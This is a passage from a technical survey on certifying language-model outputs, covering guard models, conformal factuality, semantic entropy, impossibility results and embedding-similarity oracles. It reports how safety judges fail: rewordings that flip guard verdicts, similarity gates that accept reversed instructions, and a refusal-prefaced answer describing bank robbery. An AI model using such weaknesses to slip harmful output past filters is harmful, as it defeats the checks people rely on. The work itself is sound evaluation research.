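Matching words is a crude way to detect harm. A pattern that bans the word "scapy" accepts a response that recommends a different hacking tool and rejects a refusal that mentions scapy. Patterns are no better at recognising refusals, since "I can't help" also begins "I can't help noticing an error in your script, so here is a corrected version". They work best when the requirement is about wording, such as a rule that every reply must include a fixed legal notice.

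### Trained judges

A second option is to train a classifier, or instruct a language model, to score each response. If $G(y)$ is the score, a number between 0 and 1, the acceptable set is

$$Y = \{y : G(y) \ge 0.5\},$$

or the same with another threshold. Guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are language models trained to score text for safety in this way. Nazeri and colleagues need only the oracle's verdicts, so their method works equally well with a word list, a trained classifier or a human moderator. An oracle could also test whether the response's embedding falls inside a chosen region.

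A judge can recognise a dangerous answer in words that nobody thought to list. But nobody can read the boundary of the set, because it depends on millions or billions of learned parameters. Replacing the judge with a newer version or rewording its instructions changes the set. A certificate based on a guard model also has to be worded carefully, because proving that the guard model would accept 99% of responses doesn't prove that 99% of responses are harmless.

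### Responses that a reference supports

For factual questions, the output set can be built around a reference answer. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, which is written $y^* \Rightarrow y$. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, count a response $y$ as correct if a reference $y^*$ entails it. The acceptable set is then

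$$Y = \{y : y^* \Rightarrow y\}.$$

In their example, the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the reference $y^*$ is "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The set of acceptable outputs includes "Kentucky" but not "Illinois". Mohri and Hashimoto express the same condition through the entailment set of the response, $E(y) = \{y' : y' \Rightarrow y\}$, which contains every text that implies $y$. The response is correct exactly when $y^*$ is in $E(y)$. A vaguer response has a larger entailment set, so a model can make its answer more likely to be correct by being less specific.

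Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, splits an answer into separate claims, scores the model's confidence in each, and deletes the claims that score below a threshold. To choose the threshold, they take $n$ questions whose claims have been checked against a reference. For each question, they find the lowest threshold at and above which every remaining claim is supported. They sort these $n$ values from lowest to highest and use the one with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate. With 99 questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 90th value. If a new question comes from the same source, its value is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the chosen threshold.

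With GPT-4, the method raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on FActScore, a test based on biographies, and from 75% to 95% on competition mathematics. It kept most of the claims in the original answers. The guarantee holds on average over questions, so it doesn't cover every paraphrase of one question. It holds for any definition of entailment, as long as the user has an oracle that answers yes or no, so the meaning of the result depends on the oracle.

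An empty response makes no claims, so every reference entails it. Mohri and Hashimoto need this property, because deleting everything must always be a safe last resort. In a verification problem it is a loophole, since a model that never answers satisfies the specification. One can close it by adding a minimum answer $m$ that the response must entail:

$$Y = \{y : y^* \Rightarrow y \text{ and } y \Rightarrow m\}.$$

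If $m$ is "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", the set excludes an empty output and "in the United States". It also excludes the true answer "in a log cabin in Kentucky", because the reference doesn't mention a cabin. A broader reference, such as all the Wikipedia pages about Lincoln, would avoid that mistake but make entailment harder to check.

Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025) extend conformal factuality to missing content in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*. Their system builds a summary by copying sentences from a document, and guarantees with probability at least $1-\alpha$ that the summary keeps at least a chosen fraction of the important sentences. They note that a doctor and an administrator may disagree about which parts of a hospital record are important, so the content a summary must include depends on the user. The guarantee no longer holds if a language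 model rewrites the copied sentences to make them read better.

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) requires each claim in an argument to be deducible from the question, the known facts and the claims before it. In one of its examples, a solution calculates the slope of a line in two ways and then sets the results equal. Filtering claims one at a time deletes the second calculation but keeps the step that refers to it. Every remaining claim is true, but the reader can no longer follow the reasoning. The paper reports 90% correctness by its stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the claims. It leaves "deducible" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild.

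### Responses that mean the same as each other

Without a reference answer, one can still compare the responses with each other. Two responses have the same meaning if each entails the other:

$$y \sim y' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad y \Rightarrow y' \text{ and } y' \Rightarrow y.$$

This relation sorts responses into meaning classes, and the output set can be one of the classes. The idea became popular through semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023. They sample several answers to a question, group those that entail each other, and measure how widely the probability is spread over the groups:

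$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \log_2 p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of an answer in class $c$. Suppose ten sampled answers about Australia's capital are all worded differently, but seven mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. If each wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 3.3 bits, which is the most that ten answers can have. Grouped by meaning, it is only 1.2 bits. Farquhar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that high semantic entropy helps to detect answers that a model has made up.

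Logical entailment is transitive (if $a$ entails $b$ and $b$ entails $c$, then $a$ entails $c$), so the classes would be well defined if entailment were judged perfectly. In practice, a person or a model judges each pair separately and allows for small differences. Pinneri and Louizos (2025, *Guarding the Meaning*) tested an automatic judge of paraphrases against human similarity ratings from 0 to 5. They treated a pair as equivalent if its rating was at least 4, which allows minor differences in meaning.

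Similarity in meaning may not be transitive, because minor differences can add up. "Take the tablets with food" is close to "take the tablets with a meal", which is close to "take the tablets with your main meal". But the first could mean three times a day, and the last means once. A rating of 4 out of 5 is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so neighbouring sentences can lose 0.2 and still pass. If the losses add, the first and third sentences have a similarity of only 0.6 and fail. Random mistakes by the judge can also break transitivity, even if the definition of equivalence is exact.

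If the judge's verdicts are not transitive, the classes may depend on the order of the responses. Suppose the judge accepts $a \sim b$ and $b \sim c$ but rejects $a \sim c$, and a program compares each new response with the first member of every existing class. The program produces two classes, $\{a, b\}$ and $\{c\}$, if it starts from $a$, but puts all three responses in one class if it starts from $b$. Nikitin and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 with kernel language entropy, which uses degrees of similarity instead of classes, but a verifier must eventually give a yes-or-no answer. Comparing every response with one reference response still gives a definite output set, but without transitivity this does not prove that the responses in the set agree with one another.

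### No change or no forbidden change

An output set can also be defined by what it excludes. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, whose notions of stability and validity came up earlier, illustrates the difference with two examples. In a laboratory procedure, changing "2.3g of CuSO4" to "2.2g of CuSO3" alters only a few characters but calls for a different compound. In cleaning advice, it doesn't matter whether the first word is "You" or "To", as long as the advice never tells the reader to mix bleach with ammonia, which releases toxic gas.

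Let $y_0$ be the original response, $[y_0]$ its meaning class and $F$ a set of forbidden responses. Stability requires the response to stay in $\{y_0\}$, and validity requires it to stay outside $F$. If $y_0$ is not forbidden, and $F$ never separates responses with the same meaning, then

$$\{y_0\} \subseteq [y_0] \subseteq F^c,$$

where $F^c$ contains everything outside $F$. A proof of stability therefore also proves that the meaning stays the same, which in turn proves validity. Neither implication works in reverse. If $y_0$ is itself forbidden, stability guarantees only that the model keeps giving a harmful response.

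Validity can also be much easier to prove than stability. The poisoning work trains many copies of a model on separate parts of the training data and chooses each token by a vote among the copies. An attacker who alters one training example can change at most one copy's vote. Suppose that, of 100 copies, 40 vote for "You", 35 for "To" and 5 for a harmful token, and no other token gets more than 5 votes. Changing three votes can put "To" ahead of "You", so stability fails. To bring the harmful token level with both leaders, the attacker must change at least 22 votes.

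In this framework, the attacker's target is a particular harmful sentence, which the certificate follows token by token. The certificate does not cover other sentences that give the same dangerous advice unless someone includes them. Validity is the natural property for refusals, and a meaning class suits factual answers better, but both need an oracle that can recognise meaning.

### What a partial response can settle

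Verifiers save much work if the oracle can classify a response before it is complete. Nazeri and colleagues assume that harmful text stays harmful whatever follows it. Formally, if $y$ is in the harmful set and $\hat{y}$ begins with $y$, then $\hat{y}$ is in the harmful set too. If a partial response has probability 0.002 and is already harmful, the verifier can add 0.002 to its lower bound on the probability of harm without examining the continuations. BEAVER also uses requirements that, once violated by a partial response, remain violated however the response continues.

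An opening refusal doesn't guarantee that the rest of a response is acceptable. When Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B about the best ways to rob a bank, their search found a response that first stressed that bank robbery is a serious crime, then described common tactics "for educational purposes". Such responses are rare, and the group's best lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer was about 1.3 in a million.

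| Requirement | What can be settled early | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful instructions | Failure | A later warning does not remove the instructions |
| Only supported claims | Failure | A later correction does not remove the false claim |
| All important points included | Success | Adding text does not remove a point already made |
| The request is declined | Failure | Compliance can follow an apology |
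| A clear statement that the speaker is an AI | Failure | "I am a chatbot" can precede "only joking", but a claim to be human is already a failure |

Rubin-Toles and colleagues prove that, under their definition, every beginning of a coherently factual answer is also coherently factual. An answer with a faulty beginning therefore can't be coherently factual, even if the model later corrects the mistake. People who want to allow corrections need a different output set, and their verifier has to wait until the response ends before judging it.

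For refusals, the verifier can count a response as acceptable only once the model has produced its end-of-sequence token. A model may begin with "I'm sorry, but I can't" 99% of the time, but this doesn't prove that it refuses 99% of the time. Defining a refusal as any response with this opening would make the proof easier, but the certificate would also cover a response that opens this way and then explains how to rob a bank.

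A trained judge may also break the rule that harmful text stays harmful however it continues. It might flag "The easiest way to rob a bank is" and then withdraw the flag when the sentence ends "to own one, as the old joke goes". Flagging a response whenever any partial version of it was flagged makes the judge consistent and early decisions valid, but a single false alarm partway through then rejects the whole response.

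### How guard models react to rewording

An oracle that responds to meaning should give the same verdict when someone rewords a response without changing what it says. Pinneri and Louizos tested six open guard models, a smaller and a larger version each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. They had a language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, write responses, reword them, and then discard rewordings that had changed the meaning. Each guard model scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the dividing line.

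One guard model scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41, so it classed a plain refusal as unsafe. Across the six models, the share of responses for which at least one rewording changed the verdict was:

| Score of the original response | Responses with a changed verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 (confidently unsafe) | 36% to 75% |
| Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 24% to 83% |
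| 0.75 to 1 (confidently safe) | 0.06% to 0.8% |

The top row is the most worrying for verification because a change from unsafe to safe means that rewording can move a forbidden response into the output set. Round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that this row is based on few responses, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

Some of the changes in score may also be correct, because the paraphrase judge accepted some pairs that differ in meaning. On 1,379 sentence pairs rated by people, only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a rating of at least 4 out of 5. Keeping only the pairs it accepted most confidently raised this to 92%, but these included fewer than 7% of the true paraphrases. In one pair from the study, "Don't let anyone in." became "Prevent any unauthorized access." Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90, but the second sentence allows authorized people in. To avoid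 this problem, Pinneri and Louizos also wrote two sets of 15 to 18 paraphrases by hand, one of refusals and one of expressions of agreement. The scores varied within these sets too.

They then trained each guard model to give all versions of a response the same score. When they used the average score as the target, verdicts changed less often, but partly because the models had started to call nearly everything safe, and their accuracy fell. Their preferred method sets the target based on how the scores are spread. If a few versions score much higher than the rest, it uses a low target, so that a few favourable wordings don't make the whole set look safe.

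This method lowered the rate of changed verdicts, averaged over the three score ranges, from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard and from 35% to 7% for the smaller ShieldGemma. But ShieldGemma's accuracy on a separate set of responses with human labels rose only from 48% to 49%, so a guard model can become more consistent and still be unreliable. Results on unfamiliar styles, including legal jargon and pirate talk, were mixed. For the larger Granite Guardian, the rate of changed verdicts fell from 20% to 17% on confidently unsafe responses but rose from 19% to 27% on confidently safe ones. An oracle therefore needs to be tested for both consistency under rewording and agreement with human labels on responses from the generator it will judge.

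### Adding the oracle's mistakes to the certificate

A verifier bounds how often the oracle flags a response, while users care how often a response really violates the requirement. Every true violation is either flagged or missed, so

$$\Pr[\text{violation}] = \Pr[\text{violation and flagged}] + \Pr[\text{violation and missed}].$$

Flagged violations are at most all the flagged responses, which gives

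$$\Pr[\text{violation}] \le \Pr[\text{flagged}] + \Pr[\text{violation and missed}].$$

Suppose a verifier proves that the oracle flags at most 1% of responses, and a separate test shows that violations the oracle misses make up at most 3% of responses. Then at most 4% of responses are violations. Improving the verifier can lower this bound to 3% at best, and any further reduction has to come from improving the oracle.

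The 3% is a share of all responses. If the oracle instead misses 3% of violations, it catches the other 97%, so the violation rate is at most $0.01/0.97$, or about 1.03%. Papers about judges often report only the overall error rate. That rate can still serve as the second term because it includes both false alarms and missed violations, so it is at least as large as the share of all responses that are missed violations.

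*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) provides such a bound on the overall error rate. PAC-Bayes theory bounds a model's future error using its error on a labelled sample and a measure of how complicated the model is. Lamb and colleagues start from an existing guard model and count only the complexity of the changes they make to it. They train very few new numbers and store them at low precision, so they can describe a change to an 8-billion-parameter guard model in 80 bits. A description this short can hold little information about the sample, so they can use the same labelled examples for both training and the guarantee.

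The result can supply the second term of the error budget if the labels are correct and the labelled examples are independent samples of the same prompts and responses that the oracle will be used on. The generator, its sampling settings and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) must also stay the same. If any of these changes, the bound must be recalculated on new labelled data. The bound holds with 95% confidence, so if the verifier's 1% bound does too, both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

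Both terms must also refer to the same prompts. Lamb and colleagues bound the average error over a distribution of prompts, so their result cannot support a claim about each prompt separately.

The error bounds for current judges are well above 3%. On BeaverTails, a collection of about 300,000 labelled responses, the best certificates of Lamb and colleagues bound the error at 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the guard model. Adding 1% for flagged responses gives an upper limit of about 18% to 24% on the rate of true violations. More data would lower these bounds only slightly, because most of each bound comes from errors the judges actually make.

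With a better judge, the sample size would matter more. By their formula, for an 80-bit change to a judge that makes no errors on the sample, certifying an error rate of at most 3% takes about 2,300 labelled examples. If the judge is wrong on 2% of the sample, it takes about 37,000. A separate test set can require far fewer examples. If a judge makes no errors on 99 independent examples not used in its training, ordinary statistics bound its error rate below 3% with 95% confidence. PAC-Bayes bounds are most useful when labelled data are too scarce to set some aside.

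### What impossibility proofs rule out

Several researchers have argued that no oracle can recognise harmful text perfectly. *LLM Censorship* (2023) bases its argument on Rice's theorem. By this theorem, no algorithm can look at an arbitrary program and always determine whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. Since a language model can output programs, no filter can always determine whether those programs would do something forbidden.

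A requirement is decidable if some algorithm can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether a string meets it. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can produce every finite string, a filter that never makes a mistake exists exactly when the requirement is decidable. If the requirement is decidable, the algorithm that decides it can serve as the filter. Conversely, if a perfect filter exists, one can classify any string by searching through the model's prompts and random choices until the model produces that string, then applying the filter to it. The search always ends because the model can produce every finite string, so the search and the filter together form an algorithm that decides the requirement.

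A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on all programs that perform a harmful action is not. A program can run some other calculation first and perform the action only if that calculation finishes. A perfect filter would have to determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. For such requirements, every filter misclassifies infinitely many strings, and a filter that lets nothing harmful through must also block infinitely many harmless responses.

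These results leave a lot of room for practical verification:

- If responses have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a perfect filter exists in principle as a very long list. The theorem gives no general way to construct it.
- Being wrong about infinitely many strings doesn't mean being wrong often. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed distribution of responses, some filter blocks everything harmful and blocks a harmless response as rarely as one likes.
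- A system that runs programs can watch what they do and stop a forbidden action just before it happens, even if nobody could have predicted the action from the code. This works if the system can see and stop every action.

A length limit doesn't remove every difficulty. *LLM Censorship* points out that a user can ask for an answer in a code that only they can read, so the same string may be harmless to one person and harmful to another. Even a perfect filter for a fixed set of strings can't account for this. Several harmless responses may also combine into a harmful one, which an oracle that judges each response separately cannot detect.

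*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) seems to go further. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publicised the paper's proof in June 2026, the proof shows that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that some true mathematical statements cannot be proved from a given set of rules.

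The unprovable statement in Vassilev's argument is "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is of length $> n$", where $x$ is a prompt. If a checker could prove this for large $n$, a short program could search for a prompt with such a proof and print it. That program would be shorter than $n$, which contradicts the statement. So the checker cannot prove certain facts about how far a prompt can be compressed. But determining whether a prompt is harmful doesn't require knowing how far it can be compressed, so the claim that some harmful prompt always gets through doesn't follow. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample because it lets no harmful prompt through, although such a filter is useless in practice.

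NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover from failures. This advice is sensible regardless of the proof, because attackers keep finding ways past existing guardrails. None of these results rules out proving how often a particular oracle would flag a particular model's responses, because an oracle that always returns a verdict defines a decidable set, even if some of its verdicts about harm are wrong.

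## Can a region of sentence-embedding space stand for acceptable answers?

Casadio and colleagues drew boxes around sentence vectors to define a set of inputs, and the same construction could define a set of outputs. One chooses an encoder $E$ and a region $R$ of its vector space, and accepts a response $y$ if its embedding falls inside the region:

$$Y = \{y : E(y) \in R\}.$$

$R$ might be a ball around the embedding of a reference answer, a box around several correct answers, or everything on one side of a plane. It is meant to cover correct answers that nobody has listed. A good encoder should place "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" close together, so a region around two of them may well contain the third.

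### The region works as an oracle

The encoder reads a response only after the generator has finished it. Checking it takes one encoder run and some comparisons (at most 2,048 for a box in 1,024 dimensions). The encoder and the region together are therefore an oracle, and the verifier needs no access to the generator's layers.

This removes one part of the embedding gap. A verifier that propagates a region of inputs must cover points that correspond to no text, but the oracle only receives embeddings of real responses. $R$ can therefore include points that correspond to no text, as long as it includes no embeddings of wrong answers.

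A more ambitious approach would be to compute every embedding the generator could reach and show that they all lie in $R$. This fails for almost any $R$ of interest under unrestricted sampling, because the model can produce "Sydney" as well as "Canberra". If the model is deterministic and the prompts are listed, the verifier only needs to embed each response. Computing the reachable embeddings would help only if the inputs formed a continuous region. The verifier would then have to follow that region through the generator's layers, through the choice of each token, where a tiny change can switch one word for another, and through the encoder, which is usually a transformer too. Current methods struggle to do this for a single token of GPT-2 small.

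The oracle makes some verifiers slower. A partial response can start outside $R$ and move inside as it grows, or start inside and move out. For example, "The capital isn't Sydney" doesn't answer the question, but "The capital isn't Sydney, it's Canberra" does. A verifier such as BEAVER, which saves work by rejecting partial responses, would have to check each response only once it was complete.

### Why a similarity threshold can fail

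The simplest region accepts every response whose cosine similarity to a reference $y_0$ is at least $t$. If all vectors have length 1, this is the same as a ball around $E(y_0)$, because the distance between two such vectors depends only on their cosine similarity:

$$\|u - v\| = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos(u,v))}.$$

Suppose a faithful restatement of the reference has a similarity of 0.80 to it, and a copy with "not" inserted has a similarity of 0.95. The restatement is then 0.63 away from the reference and the negated copy only 0.32 away, so no threshold accepts the restatement without also accepting the negated copy. A threshold of 0.80 or lower accepts both, one between 0.80 and 0.95 accepts only the negated copy, and a higher one rejects both.

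Sentence encoders can place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". One encoder, gte-base, gives the paraphrase a similarity score of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. Of the nine encoders tested, eight score the negation higher and the ninth scores the two equally.

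*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case for SONAR, an encoder that maps a sentence to 1,024 numbers and has a decoder that turns such vectors back into text. The original sentence said that additional funding "may be available" for a grant programme. Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98.

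Cao also measured how common the problem is, using sentence pairs that people had rated at least 0.8 out of 1 for similarity and a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. Averaged over eight encoders, the paraphrase was closer to the first sentence than the negated copy was in 77% of cases. Among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negated copy was closer in 52% of cases, though some of those pairs do differ in meaning. So the threshold often separates close paraphrases from negations, but it becomes less reliable as the wording moves away from the reference. A claim about every response fails if even one negated answer falls within the threshold.

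Adding more reference answers, each with a small ball around it, would include the restatement without widening the first ball. But as the balls shrink, the region turns into a list of answers that someone has to write. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that language models asked to write out a whole set of acceptable answers tend to omit valid ones when no compact rule describes the set.

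### What else a box encloses

A box around several correct answers avoids relying on a single reference answer, but like the input boxes, it has corners with no correct answers in them. If two correct answers lie at (1, 4) and (5, 1) in a plane, the smallest box around them includes the corner (1, 1), which is 3 units from one answer and 4 from the other. A response at that corner would count as acceptable even though it is not near either correct answer. A box in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners, and two answers can occupy at most two of them.

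Rotating the axes removes many of these corners but not the points directly between the two answers, because any convex shape, such as a box or ball, that contains two points also contains the line between them. Kersting and colleagues decoded points along such lines. In one example, the line ran from "The food at this restaurant is terrible and the service is slow" to a sentence that called the cuisine excellent and the service prompt. The midpoint decoded to "The food in this restaurant is excellent and the service is slow." If those were a restaurant's only two reviews and the model had to report one of them, a convex region containing both would also contain a point that decodes to a review nobody wrote. The decoded sentence's own embedding may not be exactly the midpoint, so this doesn't prove that the sentence would pass the test, but its embedding is probably nearby.

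Small movements can also change details. The same group added slight random noise to the vector of a sentence that estimated regulatory costs at \$29 million, with a range of \$7.7 to \$87 million. All ten decodings kept the \$29 million, but none kept the range, which became \$77–\$87 million in some, \$7.7 million to \$8.7 million in others and \$7,700 to \$8,700 in one. The decoder may have caused some of the error, but the result still suggests that sentences with very different figures can lie close together.

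### An audit of similarity thresholds in use

Software developers already use this kind of region. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) audits components of AI agent systems that compare the cosine similarity of two text embeddings with a fixed threshold. One component, from the library LlamaIndex, accepts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference is at least 0.8, so the set of embeddings it accepts is the ball described above. On Frias's test sentences, the component accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

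The audit also covered a guard in a deployed system, which was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. It did so if the similarity fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that broke the meaning, and it caught none. Their similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. One of them changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug...", with a similarity of 0.96. Fifteen faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so the two groups overlapped almost completely. Even a threshold chosen with the test results in hand reached a balanced accuracy of at most 0.58. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and bad items, and guessing gives 0.5.)

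Frias found that the score was even less reliable for changed quantities and weakened obligations than for negation, usually ranking these edits above faithful rewrites. The AUROC measures how often a faithful rewrite scores higher than a meaning-breaking one, and chance is again 0.5. It was about 0.44 for negations. For changed quantities or units it was 0.16 on one set of sentences and 0.07 on another, and for weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", it was 0.00 and 0.13.

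Word overlap explains much of this. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's main collection, a typical reversal shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original, and a full restatement shared about 6%. In all 180 comparisons, which covered 20 original sentences and nine encoder configurations, the restatement moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal did.

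The comparison behind that result changes both meaning and wording, so it does not prove that encoders ignore meaning, although Frias at first treated it as a headline finding. To separate the two effects, Frias wrote four variants of each sentence, with a faithful and a reversed version in similar words and another of each in different words. With the amount of shared wording held constant, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two best encoders, bge and mxbai, separated reversals from close paraphrases with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90.

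So the better encoders do detect the reversal, but a fixed threshold can't make use of this. The best cut-offs for similarly worded and differently worded pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, and the similarity score alone doesn't show which kind of pair it came from. An output region has to accept restatements in new words, so it requires the hard comparison, which came out wrong all 180 times.

Frias also tried to repair the guard. Switching it to mxbai gave a balanced accuracy of 0.43 on separately written sentences. A gate that took word overlap into account scored 0.75 on the guard's first set of test sentences but only 0.53 on the separately written set. This drop suggests that a region $R$ tuned on examples its designer wrote may not work on new sentences. The study is small, with 80 pairs in the balanced design, one annotator and one deployed system, so the exact figures could change a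 good deal.

### Wrong answers on the right topic

Factual errors often have no marker as obvious as "not". Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested whether embeddings can detect hallucinations, here meaning responses that the supplied documents don't support. The main score combined the response's embedding similarity to the nearest document, an entailment model's output and word-level similarity. Sinha set the threshold by conformal prediction, the same kind of ranking argument that Mohri and Hashimoto use. The method scores several hundred known hallucinations and sets the threshold so that it will reject about 95% of new ones from the same source. This guarantee doesn't limit how many good responses the method rejects.

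| Test set | Source of the hallucinations | Hallucinations rejected | Faithful responses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

On HaluEval, the method met the guarantee by rejecting every faithful response along with nearly all the hallucinations. Embedding similarity alone did no better, even with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. A method that rejected 95% of responses at random would also reject 95% of the faithful ones, so the scores in the last two rows carry little or no information. The 50% for WikiBio is better than chance, but 92% of its 238 texts were hallucinated, so that figure is based on only about 19 faithful texts.

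GPT-4o-mini, a small language model acting as a judge, caught 67% of the HaluEval hallucinations and rejected only 7% of the faithful responses. With the threshold relaxed to catch the same 67% of hallucinations, embeddings still rejected about 78% of faithful responses. Sinha's explanation is that a chatbot's mistakes keep the topic and style of a correct answer. The swapped answers in the first row belonged to other questions, and the method separated them perfectly. Someone who tested a region only on such answers would wrongly conclude that it detects falsehood, when it had only detected a change of subject.

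Sentence embeddings also distinguish numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two candidate answers, "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". The right answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The best result was 74%, from NV-Embed-v2 on numbers such as 0.8. Accuracy generally rose when the test dropped the financial context and asked only which number was above the limit, so the rest of the sentence seems to obscure the number. A ball around the embedding of "Alice owns a 20% stake" is therefore likely to include sentences that give many other stakes.

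### A learned direction instead of a distance

These results count against balls and boxes built from similarity. They don't show that the information is missing from the vector. If an encoder gives two sentences different vectors, some region contains one and excludes the other, and the difficulty is finding a region that also works for sentences not yet seen. The usual candidate is a half-space,

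$$R = \{v : w \cdot v \ge b\},$$

where $w$ is a direction learned from examples and $b$ is a threshold. Movement along $w$ decides the verdict, and movement in every other direction has no effect. A ball counts all directions equally, so large differences in wording can outweigh a small but decisive difference in meaning.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, compared the two kinds of region on safe and unsafe chatbot responses. The first method averages the embeddings of safe responses and scores a new response by its similarity to that average. The second also averages the unsafe responses and uses the direction from the unsafe average to the safe one. If $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ are the two averages, the first method gives safe responses a higher score on average only if

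$$\|\mu_s\|^2 > \mu_u \cdot \mu_s,$$

and nothing guarantees this. Take $\mu_s = (0.5, 0.2)$ and $\mu_u = (0.7, 0.2)$. Measured along the direction of $\mu_s$, the safe responses average 0.54 and the unsafe ones 0.72, so the unsafe responses look "more similar to safe". With $w = \mu_s - \mu_u = (-0.2, 0)$, the safe average scores −0.10 and the unsafe average −0.14, which is the right order. The second method always orders the averages correctly, though individual responses can still overlap.

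Kadadekar compared safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts in two human-labeled collections, so that topic couldn't reveal the label. Across four encoders, similarity to the safe average had an AUROC of 0.457 to 0.545, which is close to guessing. The direction did better with the same embeddings, at 0.588 to 0.738, but it is still a poor oracle. With the threshold set to admit about 5% of unsafe responses, it accepted only 15% to 26% of the safe responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, the easier collection.

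For sentiment, the contrast is much larger. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Naser Moghadasi, 2026) tested eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026 on sentences from film reviews. A linear classifier could tell positive from negative with up to 91.3% accuracy. Yet the average cosine similarity was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher between sentences with the same sentiment than between sentences with opposite sentiment. In the four encoders for which the paper gives figures, the direction separating the two classes accounted for 2.4% to 6.7% of the variation among vectors, too little to affect a similarity that sums over every dimension very much. Training a small network on 4,000 labelled sentences made the distances depend mainly on sentiment, but the resulting vectors agreed far less well with human ratings of general similarity.

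Sentiment isn't negation, since "the film was not bad" is mildly positive. The evidence for a usable negation direction is more mixed and depends on the encoder:

- *BERT.* *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) found 13 individual dimensions that strongly separate negated sentences from their affirmative versions.
- *General text encoders.* Cao gave more weight to dimensions that help to separate paraphrases from negations, which stretches the ball into an ellipsoid. On a hard test with three options per question, where sentences combine negation with antonyms, average accuracy for eight encoders rose from 59% to 75% with 1,000 training examples. The best model tested, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, went from 82% to 87%.
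- *CLIP*, which embeds images and captions in one space. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, found that adding "not" shifts the text vector in a fairly consistent direction. But when the query was "no umbrella", say, an image without the object outscored an image with it only 11% of the time.

Such a remedy can transfer poorly, and a direction that captures one way of denying a claim may miss others. Cao's weights raised accuracy on the harder test by only about 2 points when they were learned from simple insertions of "not", compared with 16 when they were learned from the harder sentences themselves.

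The same reply may apply to numbers. Deng and colleagues trained a linear readout to recover the number from an answer's embedding, and reported adjusted $R^2$ values above 1, which are hard to interpret. The standard formula gives such values when the embedding has more dimensions than there are test sentences, and a higher value then means a worse fit. Assuming 300 test sentences, undoing the adjustment gives an ordinary $R^2$ (where 1 is a perfect fit) of nearly 0.9 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and below zero for the much smaller MiniLM. If this is right, some encoders store the number quite accurately even though cosine similarity barely reflects it.

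Retraining the encoder is a more thorough remedy. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, used a language model to write negated and hedged versions of 31,000 sentences. They then trained an encoder called MPNet to move the negated versions away from the originals and keep the hedged ones close. Its similarities to "Global warming is real" changed as follows:

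| Sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One that calls global warming a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| One that finds too little evidence to call it real | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| One that says it is certainly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |

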